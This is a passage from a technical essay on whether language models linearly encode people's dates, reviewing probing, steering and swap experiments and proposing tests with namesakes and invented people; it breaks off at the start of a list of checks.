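Frequency may also affect whether a linear probe can read a fact that the model has learned. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied about two dozen kinds of fact, such as the largest city of a country or the chief executive of a company. For each kind, they used eight examples to build a linear map from the subject's activation in a middle layer to the final activation from which the model produces the answer. They then used the map to edit a subject's activation and measured how often the edit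 made the model give a different subject's answer.

The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers occurred together in the training data, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of subjects alone and 0.59 for answers alone. Success averaged above 0.9 for kinds of fact whose pairs occurred together at least about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds held at different points in training, so the number of occurrences seems to matter more than how long the model has trained.

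If the same applied to dates, a linear probe should work best for people whose names often occur near their year of death. But the facts tested have categories as answers, and each threshold is an average for a whole kind of fact. A date probe also trains on thousands of people, so it could find a direction from famous people and apply it to obscure ones. OLMo-7B named the correct constellation for 84% of stars, but edits worked only 44% of the time, and each star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average. A linear probe might likewise fail on obscure people whose dates the model can state, so a negative result would not show that the model lacks those dates.

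Merullo and colleagues also estimated the frequency of an answer from the quality of the linear map, and about 70% of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. But they used several measurements of each map, so this doesn't show that a probe could read frequency from one activation.

Recall usually improves with frequency too. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether OLMo recalled it, from early in training. The effect varies between models. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), recall for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.24 for the least popular entities to 0.39 for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout stayed between 0.06 and 0.08.

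### Names shared between training and test data

A probe can also memorise dates from its training set and reuse them for test items that share a name with training items. Suppose the release dates in a set of songs have a standard deviation of 20 years, but each artist's release dates have a standard deviation of 7 years. If a random split put songs by every artist in both the training and test sets, a probe that memorised each artist's average date would have an R² of about 1 − (7/20)², or 0.88. That is about as high as Gurnee and Tegmark's best result for artworks.

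Their split by creator, a type of grouped split, prevents this. They also grouped buildings in one complex, such as an airport, in their New York dataset. But grouping by creator leaves the creator's name in the input. With "Stephen King's It", the probe might predict from the period in which King writes, which the language model learned, and not from the date of the novel. Testing whether the predictions put each creator's works in the right order would help to distinguish the two.

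Gurnee and Tegmark describe no grouping for historical figures, although members of a family often share a surname and live close together in time. If a probe is trained on Lorenzo de' Medici, who died in 1492, the shared surname helps it estimate the death year of his grandfather Cosimo, who died in 1464. Headlines about the same event create a similar problem because they usually appear within days of each other.

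Listing the same person under two names is a confound, because both entries have exactly the same date. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) found that activations for different mentions of one entity cluster together in early layers, and that these clusters are almost linearly separable from those of other entities, even in only 20 dimensions. A probe could therefore learn a date from "Mark Twain" and reuse it for "Samuel Clemens". Matching entries by database identifier would catch this pair, but removing duplicate spellings wouldn't.

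To build a grouped split, a researcher links all items that share a creator, family, event or identifier, and keeps each set of linked items on the same side of the split. Linking everyone with the same surname can group unrelated people, such as hundreds of Smiths. Restricting the links to rare surnames and known relatives avoids most of this. The researcher can then estimate leakage by comparing the probe's scores on a random split and a grouped split with equally large training sets. This comparison uses the real dates, whereas a control task gives each recurring token a random year.

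### A stored string or a graded value

A grouped split can't detect memorisation by the language model itself. The model may have learned to follow "Carl Sagan died in" with the characters "1996", as it might learn a telephone number, without having an internal quantity that places 1996 near 1995. If the activation at the end of the name contains those digits, a linear probe can predict the year from them, as it can with written dates.

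A model's errors can help show whether it stores a number as digits or as a graded value. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most of the wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit, and often not the last one. The same analysis could apply to recalled dates. For Sagan's death in 1996, a model that stores digits might give 1896 or 1966, while a model that reads a graded value should more often give 1994 or 1998. There should be plenty of errors to study, since models gave wrong years for 37–47% of the founding-year questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. But a model that writes years one digit at a time can make digit errors even if it has a graded value internally, so a pattern of near misses would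 be more informative than one of wrong digits.

Another approach is to ask for something other than the year. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) asks whether a model that has learned that Joe Biden was born in 1942 can determine whether he was born in an odd year. That question depends only on the last digit, so a memorised string is enough to answer it. An approximate value is more useful for deciding which of two people died first, and a model that uses one should make fewer errors as the gap between the deaths grows.

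Asking for the same year in two calendars tests whether a model can express one value in two ways. The Japanese calendar counts years within an emperor's era, so 1990 is Heisei 2. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, asked eleven models for the birth years of Japanese people in both calendars. The models developed for Japanese converted Gregorian years to Japanese ones almost perfectly, but every model recalled birth years more accurately in the Gregorian calendar.

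They then checked the models' Gregorian answers for people whose Japanese birth year the model had recalled correctly. Some of the models developed for Japanese were right more than 80% of the time, but others were right only about half the time. If a model retrieved one value and expressed it in either calendar, it should nearly always be right in both when it is right in one. Failed conversion from a Gregorian year can't easily explain the wrong Gregorian answers, because the Japanese answers were correct. A more natural explanation is that the models memorised separate strings for the two calendars, although the prompts also differed and some correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

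Sasaki and colleagues also compared frequency with accuracy in a task that asked for the date ten years later, across a change of era. In the one model whose training data they could search, accuracy correlated at 0.996 with how often years of the new era appeared. But the correlation is based on only four changes of era, and the models generally did better on the recent ones, so it can't separate the effect of frequency from that of recency.

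People whose year of death never appears in the training text would provide a more direct test. Researchers can search for them in the training data of open models such as OLMo. A model can't have memorised a date that wasn't in its training text, so if a probe dated these people as accurately as equally famous people with stated dates, it would have to be using something else. That could be a graded value that the model inferred from their contemporaries and events, or just the vocabulary around their names, so the test would also need the static-embedding baseline.

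## Interventions on the direction a probe finds

A probe reads activations without changing them, so its score can't show whether the language model uses what the probe finds. If no later part of the network responds to the direction *v*, activations can vary along *v* with the year of death without affecting the model's output. A probe may also combine other information into a date that the model itself never computes. For example, Sagan's activation could contain "astronomer" and "television" because both help to predict the next words, and the probe could work out a date from them. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility for their own probes.

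*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which does not study dates, describes a direction in each of three models that predicted when the model would abandon an answer. Removing the most predictive direction from the activations reduced the rate of abandoned answers by 4.8 percentage points. Removing either of the other two had no effect on behaviour, although even the least predictive did clearly better than chance.

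### Adding a direction and swapping a component

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activation along it during a run and observing the output. The simplest change, often called steering, replaces the activation *a* with *a* + α*v*, where *v* is a unit vector along the direction and α sets the size of the change.

A swap takes the dose from another person. Suppose that the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s. The new activation is

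$$a' = a_{\text{base}} + (v^\top a_{\text{src}} - v^\top a_{\text{base}})\,v$$

The bracketed term is the distance between the two people's activations along *v*. The swap moves the base person's activation to the source's position along *v* and leaves its components at right angles to *v* unchanged. If the model uses *v* for birth years, the year it outputs should move towards the 1980s.

### A time neuron and birth-year directions

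Gurnee and Tegmark ran an early test on single neurons. Each MLP neuron has one set of weights for reading the activation and another for writing to it, and they looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a date probe. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. When they fixed its activation at a range of values, the model's predicted next digit changed for prompts of the form "was written in 19" about a song, a film and a book.

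For comparison, they did the same with the first nine neurons in the layer, which they called "random". This is a weak control, because most neurons in a layer probably have little influence on the next digit. Neurons that write equally strongly to the digits would have been a better one.

They also set the time neuron to zero and listed the ten places in a set of Wikipedia articles where the model's prediction worsened most. The model had to predict a digit of a year in only two of them, and part of a title or name in the other eight, such as the title of a band's third album. The neuron might supply a date that helps the model recall the right album, or it might encode other information about popular culture.

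In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) steered whole directions instead. They used partial least squares to find the directions in activation space that vary most closely with a target, which was the year the model stated, whether or not it was correct. With a single target, the first direction weights each number in the activation by its covariance with the year. Each later direction does the same with what remains after the earlier ones are removed. For Llama-2-13B, seven directions predicted stated birth years with an R² of 0.91.

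They then added one direction at a time to the activations around a name, over five layers and up to four tokens. These are some of the answers when they asked for Karl Popper's year of birth, which is 1902:

| Dose | Direction 1 | Direction 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
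| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

Over 100 held-out people, the rank correlation between the dose and the stated birth year averaged 0.84. But rank correlation measures only order. For direction 5 it was 0.98, although the answers stayed near 1880 for most negative doses and jumped from 1968 to 2012 at the positive end. When Heinzerling and Inui steered the population of Zittau, a German town, the answer rose from 40,000 to 7.5 billion. They suspect some of the jumps come from tokenization and from numbers common in the training text, such as the population of the Earth.

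The directions also had side effects. Steering along a birth-year direction changed the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. This is partly expected, since a person born later will usually die later. The averages over all properties are more worrying. In Llama-2-13B, the correlation was 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In Llama-2-7B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53, so steering a property was hardly more specific than raising numbers in general.

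El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether models also use these directions to compare people, as in "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They added the first partial least squares direction at the end of the second name and counted how many answers flipped. For birth and death years in Llama 3 8B, this flipped clearly more answers than adding a random direction, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. The gap was small for latitudes, but the model was barely better than chance at comparing them even without the intervention.

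El-Shangiti and colleagues count flips in both directions together. Moving Messi's birth later should turn some answers from "no" to "yes" and none from "yes" to "no", so separate counts would have shown whether the model compared the new years or the intervention just disrupted its answers. They also note that the results depend heavily on the strength of the intervention and that they did not explore this fully.

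### An accurate probe with no control

A better probe does not necessarily find a better direction for steering. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) gave Llama-2-7B the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999, each followed by "was born in 19", so that the next token is the decade digit. They trained probes on the layer 8 activation at the end of the name to predict the true year of birth, rescaled to a variance of 1. One probe used ordinary least squares, and the others used ridge regression with different penalties.

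For comparison, they also trained a direction on the results of swaps alone, using distributed alignment search, the method behind the OLMo2 year direction.

After each swap, they computed the expected decade, $\sum_d d\,P(d)$, where $P(d)$ is the model's probability for the digit $d$. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the expected decade and the source person's decade. The ridge probe below is the one with the lowest intervention loss.

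| Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Angle to the causally trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | | 13.7 | |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Causally trained | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probe predicted birth years best, with a loss equivalent to an R² of 0.93, but swapping along its direction had no more effect than leaving the model alone. Its direction was nearly at right angles to the causally trained direction.

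Much of that R² came from overfitting. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the people, the least-squares loss rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on the held-out people, about what the earlier noise calculation would predict. The ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Still, a held-out loss of 0.38 corresponds to an R² of 0.62, which many probing studies would report as a success.

A held-out test won't always identify a probe that fails at steering. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the least-squares probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out sequences, but steering with it still had almost no effect.

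### Why unpenalised weights grow

The explanation starts by rotating the activations to their principal components. The coordinates are then uncorrelated across people, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each component. Let $z_j$ be person *j*'s coordinate on one component and $f_j$ the person's birth year, both with their means removed. The weight *w* minimises

$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

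Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of people, *n*, gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between the component and the birth year, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along the component.

Suppose that a component has nothing to do with birth years. In a finite sample, its covariance will still be about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$ in size, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the birth years. With λ at zero, least squares divides this by $\sigma_v^2$, so

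$$|w_{\text{OLS}}| \approx \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_v\sqrt{n}}$$

The component's weight grows without limit as the variance of the activations along it approaches zero. A ridge penalty prevents this by keeping the divisor at or above λ/*n*, so the weight is at most about $\sigma_v\sigma_f\sqrt{n}/\lambda$, which shrinks to zero as the variance does.

With 8,000 people, least squares gives a typical weight of 1.1 to a useless component with a standard deviation of 0.01, but only 0.15 to a useful component with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3 with the birth year. The ridge penalty at λ = 10,000, the value for the ridge probe in the table, reduces the useless component's weight to 0.00009 and the useful one's only to 0.11.

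Each useless component adds little to the prediction because the activations hardly vary along it. But Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 components, and the useless ones can together determine the weight vector's direction. Emneby and colleagues found that 3,976 components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. The activations had a variance of 0.02 along the least-squares direction and 3.8 along the ridge direction, so swaps along the least-squares direction moved them much less.

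Components that were useless individually might still have had an effect in combination. A distributed alignment search within the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights found no direction that changed the output. These components held only about 35% of the squared weight, so the check was not exhaustive.

The ridge direction largely ignored the component with the largest variance (25,570), so ridge regression does not just choose whatever varies most. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances with the target alone, which is also how partial least squares chooses its first direction. This may help explain why Heinzerling and Inui could steer with partial least squares directions without tuning a penalty. In Llama-2-7B, however, too large a penalty made control worse again.

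### How much control the ridge direction gives

The ridge direction gives only partial control. Its intervention loss corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 without a swap. If every swap moved the expected decade the same fraction of the way to the source's decade, that fraction would be about 28%.

The loss could also fall because the swap made the model unsure of the decade, which would move the expected decade towards the middle, whoever the source was. For randomly paired people, an intervention that always gave the average decade would score about half of 13.7, close to the ridge probe's 7.1, provided that the model's answers vary about as much as the true decades. Emneby and colleagues also plot the actual shifts against the expected ones, but a drift towards the middle would produce a rising line there too. Keeping the base person fixed and changing the source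 would distinguish this drift from real control, because only real control makes the output follow the source.

They chose the ridge penalty by its intervention loss, so the table shows the best of about a dozen candidates. It doesn't show how well a probe would steer the model if the penalty were tuned for prediction, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's work. The results for dates also come from a single language model, and apart from the split described above, they held out no people when fitting the probes. The argument about noise explains why least squares is likely to find a poor direction, but it doesn't guarantee that ridge regression will find a good one.

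### Steering along a curve

If a model represents years along a curve, as Karkada and colleagues' theory suggests, moving an activation in a single direction will take it off the curve. Modell instead steered Llama-2-7B using the curve described earlier for the release dates of songs, films and books. For a target year *z*, the intervention adds αφ(*z*) to the activation at the end of the title, where φ(*z*) is the point on the curve for that year.

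Modell tested steering on 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, at every layer and with 70 target years. Modell measured the probability that the model would give a year within two years of the target. Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. It became much weaker after layer 15 and had no effect from about layer 20 onward.

Probes can read the release date from those later layers about as well as from the middle ones, so the date remains decodable at the end of the title after it has stopped affecting the answer. By then, the model has probably copied the information it needs into later tokens. A researcher who chose the layer by R² alone could easily steer too late and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the date.

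To check for side effects, Modell measured how often the model completed the prompt with a year. The rate hardly changed, except when the target was in the 1950s. The size of the intervention is a bigger concern. By the paper's formulas, α = 1 would add the average displacement of works from the target year, but the experiment used α = 100. The model still answered with years, but its activations must have been far from any it produces without intervention.

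Modell's experiment doesn't compare steering along the curve with steering along a straight line, but *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along the fitted curve moved the probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday in order, while steering along a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that linear steering of a numerical mean pushed a model's predictions further from the intended distribution than steering along the curve did. So jumps under linear steering, like those in the answers about Popper, don't rule out a graded representation.

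### Words, centuries and digits can steer too

Static word embeddings can match much of a date probe's accuracy, but they produce no text, so they have no output to steer. Barenholtz therefore doesn't apply the static-embedding baseline to causal findings. A successful intervention shows that something along the direction affects the year the model outputs, which the baseline can't show.

An intervention that changes a model's answer may still be acting on a word association. If a model guesses a person's birth year from the style of the name, swapping the features for old-fashioned and modern names will change its answer. In an open question such as the one about Popper, a century feature could move the answer from the 1800s to the 1900s. The OLMo2 year direction only needed to separate past years from future ones.

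Emneby and colleagues' prompt rules out a pure century feature, because it already contains "19". But a stored decade digit would be enough. Suppose that the activation contains one of ten vectors, $u_0$ to $u_9$, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, so that the digits have no order inside the model. If the decades are equally common, a regression on the birth decade finds a direction proportional to

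$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} (k - 4.5)\,u_k$$

A swap from a person born in the 1980s to one born in the 1920s then leaves 0.82 of $u_2$ and adds 0.25 of $u_8$ and 0.33 of $u_9$. The expected decade rises, and it rises more for a later source, even though the order comes entirely from the probe's labels. The full distribution over digits would show this, because most of the probability should stay on 2, with 9 gaining more than 8. If the model reads a graded value, the probability should instead gather around a decade between the two people's, or around the source's.

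A direction that all people share may also be only a small part of how a model handles time. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that hold only in certain years. It copied the whole activation at the end of the subject's name from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, which moved the answer towards the one correct for the first year. Adding an average year offset, estimated from other subjects, recovered at most about a quarter of this effect in any of the four models, and the rest was specific to the subject.

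### Doses, side effects and comparison directions

A convincing test would steer by many different amounts, all within the range that occurs naturally along the direction. The stated year should change by about the intended amount, not just in the right order, and small amounts of steering should give nearby years. The same steering should not change unrelated numbers, such as the elevation of the person's birthplace, and the model should still answer fluently and with a year.

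Intervening along random directions tests whether any change of the same size to the activation would have the same effect. The sizes need to match because a larger change is more likely to disturb the output. In a swap, the size depends on the variance along the direction. At layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, the largest component alone gives a random direction a variance of about 6 on average, compared with 3.8 for the ridge direction, so random swaps would be a reasonably demanding control there. A direction from a probe trained on shuffled years would be a useful second control.

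*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the effects of removing small sets of features, using a probe for whether statements are true. Removing the probe's whole direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed it on 6.8%, and removing random features changed it on 0.7%. The most effective set of features changed it on 12.1%, and contained features that were aligned with the probe and to which the model's output was also sensitive. Alignment with a probe alone is therefore a poor guide to which features most affect the model's behaviour.

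Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend another comparison, swapping the whole activation. This involves no training, so it shows how much the source's activation at that point changes the output. Emneby and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unclear whether the remaining loss comes from an imperfect direction or from birth-year information elsewhere in the network.

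Swapping activations along a learned direction can change the output more than swapping the whole activation. Suppose the source and base activations differ by (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Swapping the whole activation changes the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, because the swap also moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the source and base do not differ. Tanyel and Ayvaz found this kind of excess at most of the places they tested inside models when they trained directions with the usual loss for distributed alignment search, which keeps falling as the effect grows. Training the directions to match the effect of the whole swap removed most of the excess.

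### Activations that never occur naturally

In the extreme case, the output depends only on the second coordinate. Swapping the whole activation then has no effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between the two coordinates still changes the output by 0.5. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The direction combines two parts: one that differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant one that affects the output but normally doesn't vary. They found directions like this in real models, including in tests of factual recall, and argue that the problem is less likely in the residual stream than inside an MLP layer.

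Swaps keep each value along the direction within its natural range, but the combination of that value with the rest of the activation can still be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*. Taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc. The paper reports that several common interventions produce such activations in practice. This is harmless if the rest of the network doesn't respond to the difference, but it can activate pathways that the model never uses on ordinary text.

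In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models to measure this risk. The pathways were inactive on all ordinary test prompts, so the models behaved as before. On a task about gender, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps from distributed alignment search worked mainly through the planted pathways.

A similar failure could affect birth years if a swap gave a silent-film actor's activation the birth-year component of someone born in the 1980s. Researchers can check for this by measuring whether the changed activation is further from its nearest natural neighbours than natural activations are from one another. They can also choose a source who resembles the base person in everything but age, such as a younger actor from the same country, so that the swap produces a combination that might have appeared in the model's training data.

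## Tests that separate an encoded value from its correlates

A held-out score can show that activations vary with dates, and an intervention can show that a direction affects a model's answers. Neither result is enough to show that the model encodes a person's year of death. The full argument needs four premises:

1. A probe predicts the year for people outside its training data.
2. No correlate in the input predicts the year as well as the activation does.
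3. The activations vary gradually with the year, and don't just contain codes for groups such as centuries.
4. The model uses what the probe finds.

If all four are true, the case for an encoded value is strong. But a model could encode dates even if one were false, so a failed test doesn't always count against encoding.

### How a model could fail a premise and still encode dates

A probe trained on true dates will score badly on a small model that has learned the wrong year for most people, even if the model's activations contain those wrong years in perfect order. Heinzerling and Inui avoided this problem by training the probe on the year the model stated.

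The premise about correlates is the most doubtful. A historian who dates an unsigned letter from its spelling and vocabulary has an estimate of the date. Similarly, a model might combine "planets", "television" and the style of a name into an estimate of 1990 for Carl Sagan, then use that estimate to answer questions. Word associations would then predict the year as well as the activation does, because the model derived its estimate from them.

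Taken literally, the premise is never true. Once training has fixed the model's weights, the activation *a* is a function of the input text *x*, and so

$$I(y; a) \le I(y; x)$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and *y* is the year. No activation can contain more information about the year than the text that produced it. The premise is only useful if "correlate" means something simple, such as an average of static word vectors.

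A model may learn to encode a value from even a simple correlate of it. Karkada and colleagues showed how training on word associations can produce vectors that vary smoothly with time. They describe language models as developing "a form of perceptual grounding" from text alone, for example when colour words form a colour wheel. Association is therefore a rival explanation only if the probe's prediction follows the words rather than the date when the two disagree.

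The premise about gradual variation excludes some workable ways of storing a year. A computer stores 1996 as binary digits and can still subtract 1934 from it. Finding a separate code for each digit would be evidence against a graded value, but not against the model having the year. The boundary between groups and a scale is also blurred, because group codes become a scale when there are enough overlapping reference points. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that models have such points and expect larger models to have more of them.

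Finally, a model may encode a date that it doesn't use in a given test. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that training encourages a model to represent, at the end of a name, information that could help answer any question that might follow. If the text goes on to ask about Sagan's profession, removing his year of death should not change the answer. The model may also have a second copy of the date elsewhere. An intervention that has no effect on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model never uses the date.

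### Information and representation

Philosophers distinguish between carrying information about something and representing it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives tree rings as an example of carrying information, because their number correlates with the tree's age whether or not anything uses it. A representation must also affect what the system does, in a way that depends on what it is about. By this standard, a probe's held-out score shows only that an activation carries information about the date.

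Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property:

- **Information:** a probe can predict the property from them.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can be wrong about the property.

To test whether a model uses a property it encodes, researchers can reduce the information about that property in an activation, leave other information alone, and check whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows in advance how the rest of the network uses the activation, so Harding requires the intervention to reduce the information available to every successful probe that might plausibly work the way the network does. One probe isn't enough, because it may rely on a direction that doesn't affect the output. Emneby and colleagues' least-squares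 probe, for example, predicted birth years, but its direction had no effect on the model's answers.

The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. Suppose a model answers that Sagan died in 1896, and probes decode 1896 from the activation at his name. An intervention that moves the activation towards 1996 and changes nothing else should correct the answer.

Philosophers disagree about how many of these criteria a definition of representation needs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has an information condition almost identical to Harding's, but objects that tying representation to one task makes the concept less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three criteria. In one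 of its examples, a network treats two different inputs as the same, which helps explain why it outputs the wrong label. For dates, errors are valuable evidence under any of these definitions, because they separate the model's estimate from the true year.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give a mathematical definition of a "world model". Applied to dates, it has four parts. The function α turns history into text, $f_1$ is the network up to the layer with the probe, *g* is the probe, and φ assigns each person *w* a year of death. The activations contain a world model if *g* and φ are both simple and

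$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

An accurate date probe approximately satisfies this definition, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result as the probe. It is *emergent* if no simple function of the output gives that result. It is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it.

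One objection to Gurnee and Tegmark's timelines is that it would take more work to show they are learned, because word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of many facts about the world. Whether this objection holds depends on what counts as the input. Llama-2 receives only the tokens of a name, while GloVe's vectors summarise six billion tokens of text. If GloVe matched Llama-2, this would show that a much simpler method can learn the date from a large body of text, not that the date was already in the tokens.

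The emergence condition affects the choice of prompt. Finding a date in the activations is more interesting after a name alone, when the next word could be almost anything, than after "was born in 19", when the model has to output the decade digit next and so would be expected to encode it.

### The dispute over "literal world models"

The first version of Gurnee and Tegmark's paper concluded that language models learn "literal world models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in 2023 that he had little doubt about the results but sharply disagreed with the argument. Texts that mention Dallas often mention Austin too, so we should expect some correlation between activations and locations. Researchers had already recovered rough geography from text with much older methods. Marcus argued that something that merely correlates with space or time doesn't represent it, and that a world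 model should be usable for other purposes, such as navigation.

Marcus also quotes a test from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe had placed some North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis suggested asking the language model how far one of those cities is from a correctly placed one. If the answer doesn't reflect the misplaced position, the model probably isn't using the map the probe recovered. Davis was willing to bet at very long odds that the answer wouldn't reflect it.

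The test is a good one because it looks at errors, and it would work for dates. Researchers could take people whom the probe dates too late and ask the model which of two people died first. But some of the probe's error is its own. If the error in the model's estimate is *m* and the probe adds an unrelated error *e*, then answers based on the model's estimate would have errors that follow the probe's errors with a slope of only

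$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

A weak relation between the two errors wouldn't refute the timeline, because the slope would be only a third if the probe caused two-thirds of the error variance. A strong relation could arise without a timeline if a misleading name caused both errors separately.

In the later version of their paper, Gurnee and Tegmark claim to have found only the "basic ingredients" of a world model. They conjecture that a fuller causal model builds on these ingredients, but say they don't show this. Barenholtz claims, more narrowly than Marcus, that decoding accuracy and success on held-out items can't distinguish a representation of the world from word associations, and explicitly doesn't claim that language models lack internal models.

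Fixed vectors for people match Llama-2-7B's R² for year of death, which supports Barenholtz's claim. This result doesn't show that language models have only correlations and no timeline, because a model could have built a timeline from those correlations. Barenholtz proposes testing items whose dates differ from what their names and associations would suggest.

### Setting the date against the wording

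**Names from the wrong era.** The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis died in 1975, and the science fiction writer Octavia Butler in 2006. Averaged word vectors would probably date both too early, because "Aristotle" and "Octavia" appear so often in texts about antiquity. Researchers could find many such people by looking for large errors in the static baseline, then fit

$$p = \alpha + \beta y + \gamma b$$

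where *p* is the prediction from the language model's activation, *y* is the true year and *b* is the baseline's prediction. If the probe only picks up the words in the name, β should be near zero. A positive γ is harder to interpret. A model that isn't sure who someone is should give some weight to the name, so γ can be positive even if the activation encodes an estimated year.

**Namesakes.** The philosopher Francis Bacon died in 1626 and the painter in 1992. The clue has to come before the name, as in "the painter Francis Bacon", because attention reaches only backwards. But "painter" and "philosopher" have associations of their own, so researchers also need to measure their effect on an invented name, such as Thomas Harrow:

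$$D = \big[p(\text{painter Bacon}) - p(\text{philosopher Bacon})\big] - \big[p(\text{painter Harrow}) - p(\text{philosopher Harrow})\big]$$

With averaged word vectors, each word adds a fixed amount to the prediction, so *D* is exactly zero. If the probe predicted the true dates for the two Bacons and the job titles did not change its prediction for Harrow, *D* would be 366 years.

A model could pass both tests by using what it associates with the person. It may link the full name "Aristotle Onassis" to oil tankers and Jacqueline Kennedy, which would be enough to place him in the twentieth century.

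**Invented people.** An invented person has no such associations, and a description can supply a date without digits. The simplest is "died the year the Berlin Wall fell", but a probe could get 1989 from the words "Berlin Wall" alone, because they occur mostly in texts about the late twentieth century. A better description places the death some number of years before or after the event.

This table shows what each of the four explanations for a good probe score predicts:

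| What the probe detects | Aristotle Onassis (1975) | Extra gap between the Bacons (*D*) | Invented person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded year | Near 1975 | About 366 years | Follows the described year |
| Century membership | About 1950 | About 300 years | Changes only with the century |
| Lexical correlates | Much too early | None | Follows the words, whatever year they describe |
| Memorised labels | The year stored for a similar name | None | Ignores the description |

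### Kimberly Voss and the fall of Constantinople

One example uses an invented person, Kimberly Voss. The text is "Kimberly Voss died four decades after the fall of Constantinople. Kimberly Voss", and the probe uses the activation at the end. Constantinople fell in 1453, so she died in 1493. Her first name suggests the twentieth century, and "Constantinople" suggests the Middle Ages.

One prediction wouldn't be informative, since the probe's typical error is about 210 years. But changing "four decades" to "one decade" and "after" to "before", separately and together, gives four descriptions, counting the original, and all of them place her death in the fifteenth century. The predictions below don't include the probe's error. Those for word associations and memorised labels are made up, but any numbers with the same pattern would work.

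| Description | Encoded year | Century | Word associations | Memorised label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decade after | 1463 | 1450 | 1700 | 1990 |
| Four decades after | 1493 | 1450 | 1710 | 1990 |
| One decade before | 1443 | 1450 | 1690 | 1990 |
| Four decades before | 1413 | 1450 | 1700 | 1990 |

Changing "one decade" to "four decades" should move the date 30 years later in a sentence with "after" and 30 years earlier in one with "before". These two changes differ by 60 years if the probe picks up an encoded year, and by zero if it picks up averaged word associations, a century code or a memorised label. Word associations give zero because "four" has the same effect in both sentences.

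Real predictions would show a smaller difference. A probe with an R² of 0.78 pulls its predictions towards the mean, so they change by only about 0.78 years for each year of real difference, and a difference of 60 years shrinks to 47. Predictions for people with the same true date also scatter by about 186 years. If the errors in the four sentences were independent, the test would need about 570 invented names to put the difference three standard errors from zero. Fewer should be enough in practice, because each name appears in all four sentences and some of its error will cancel.

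The test needs a few checks:

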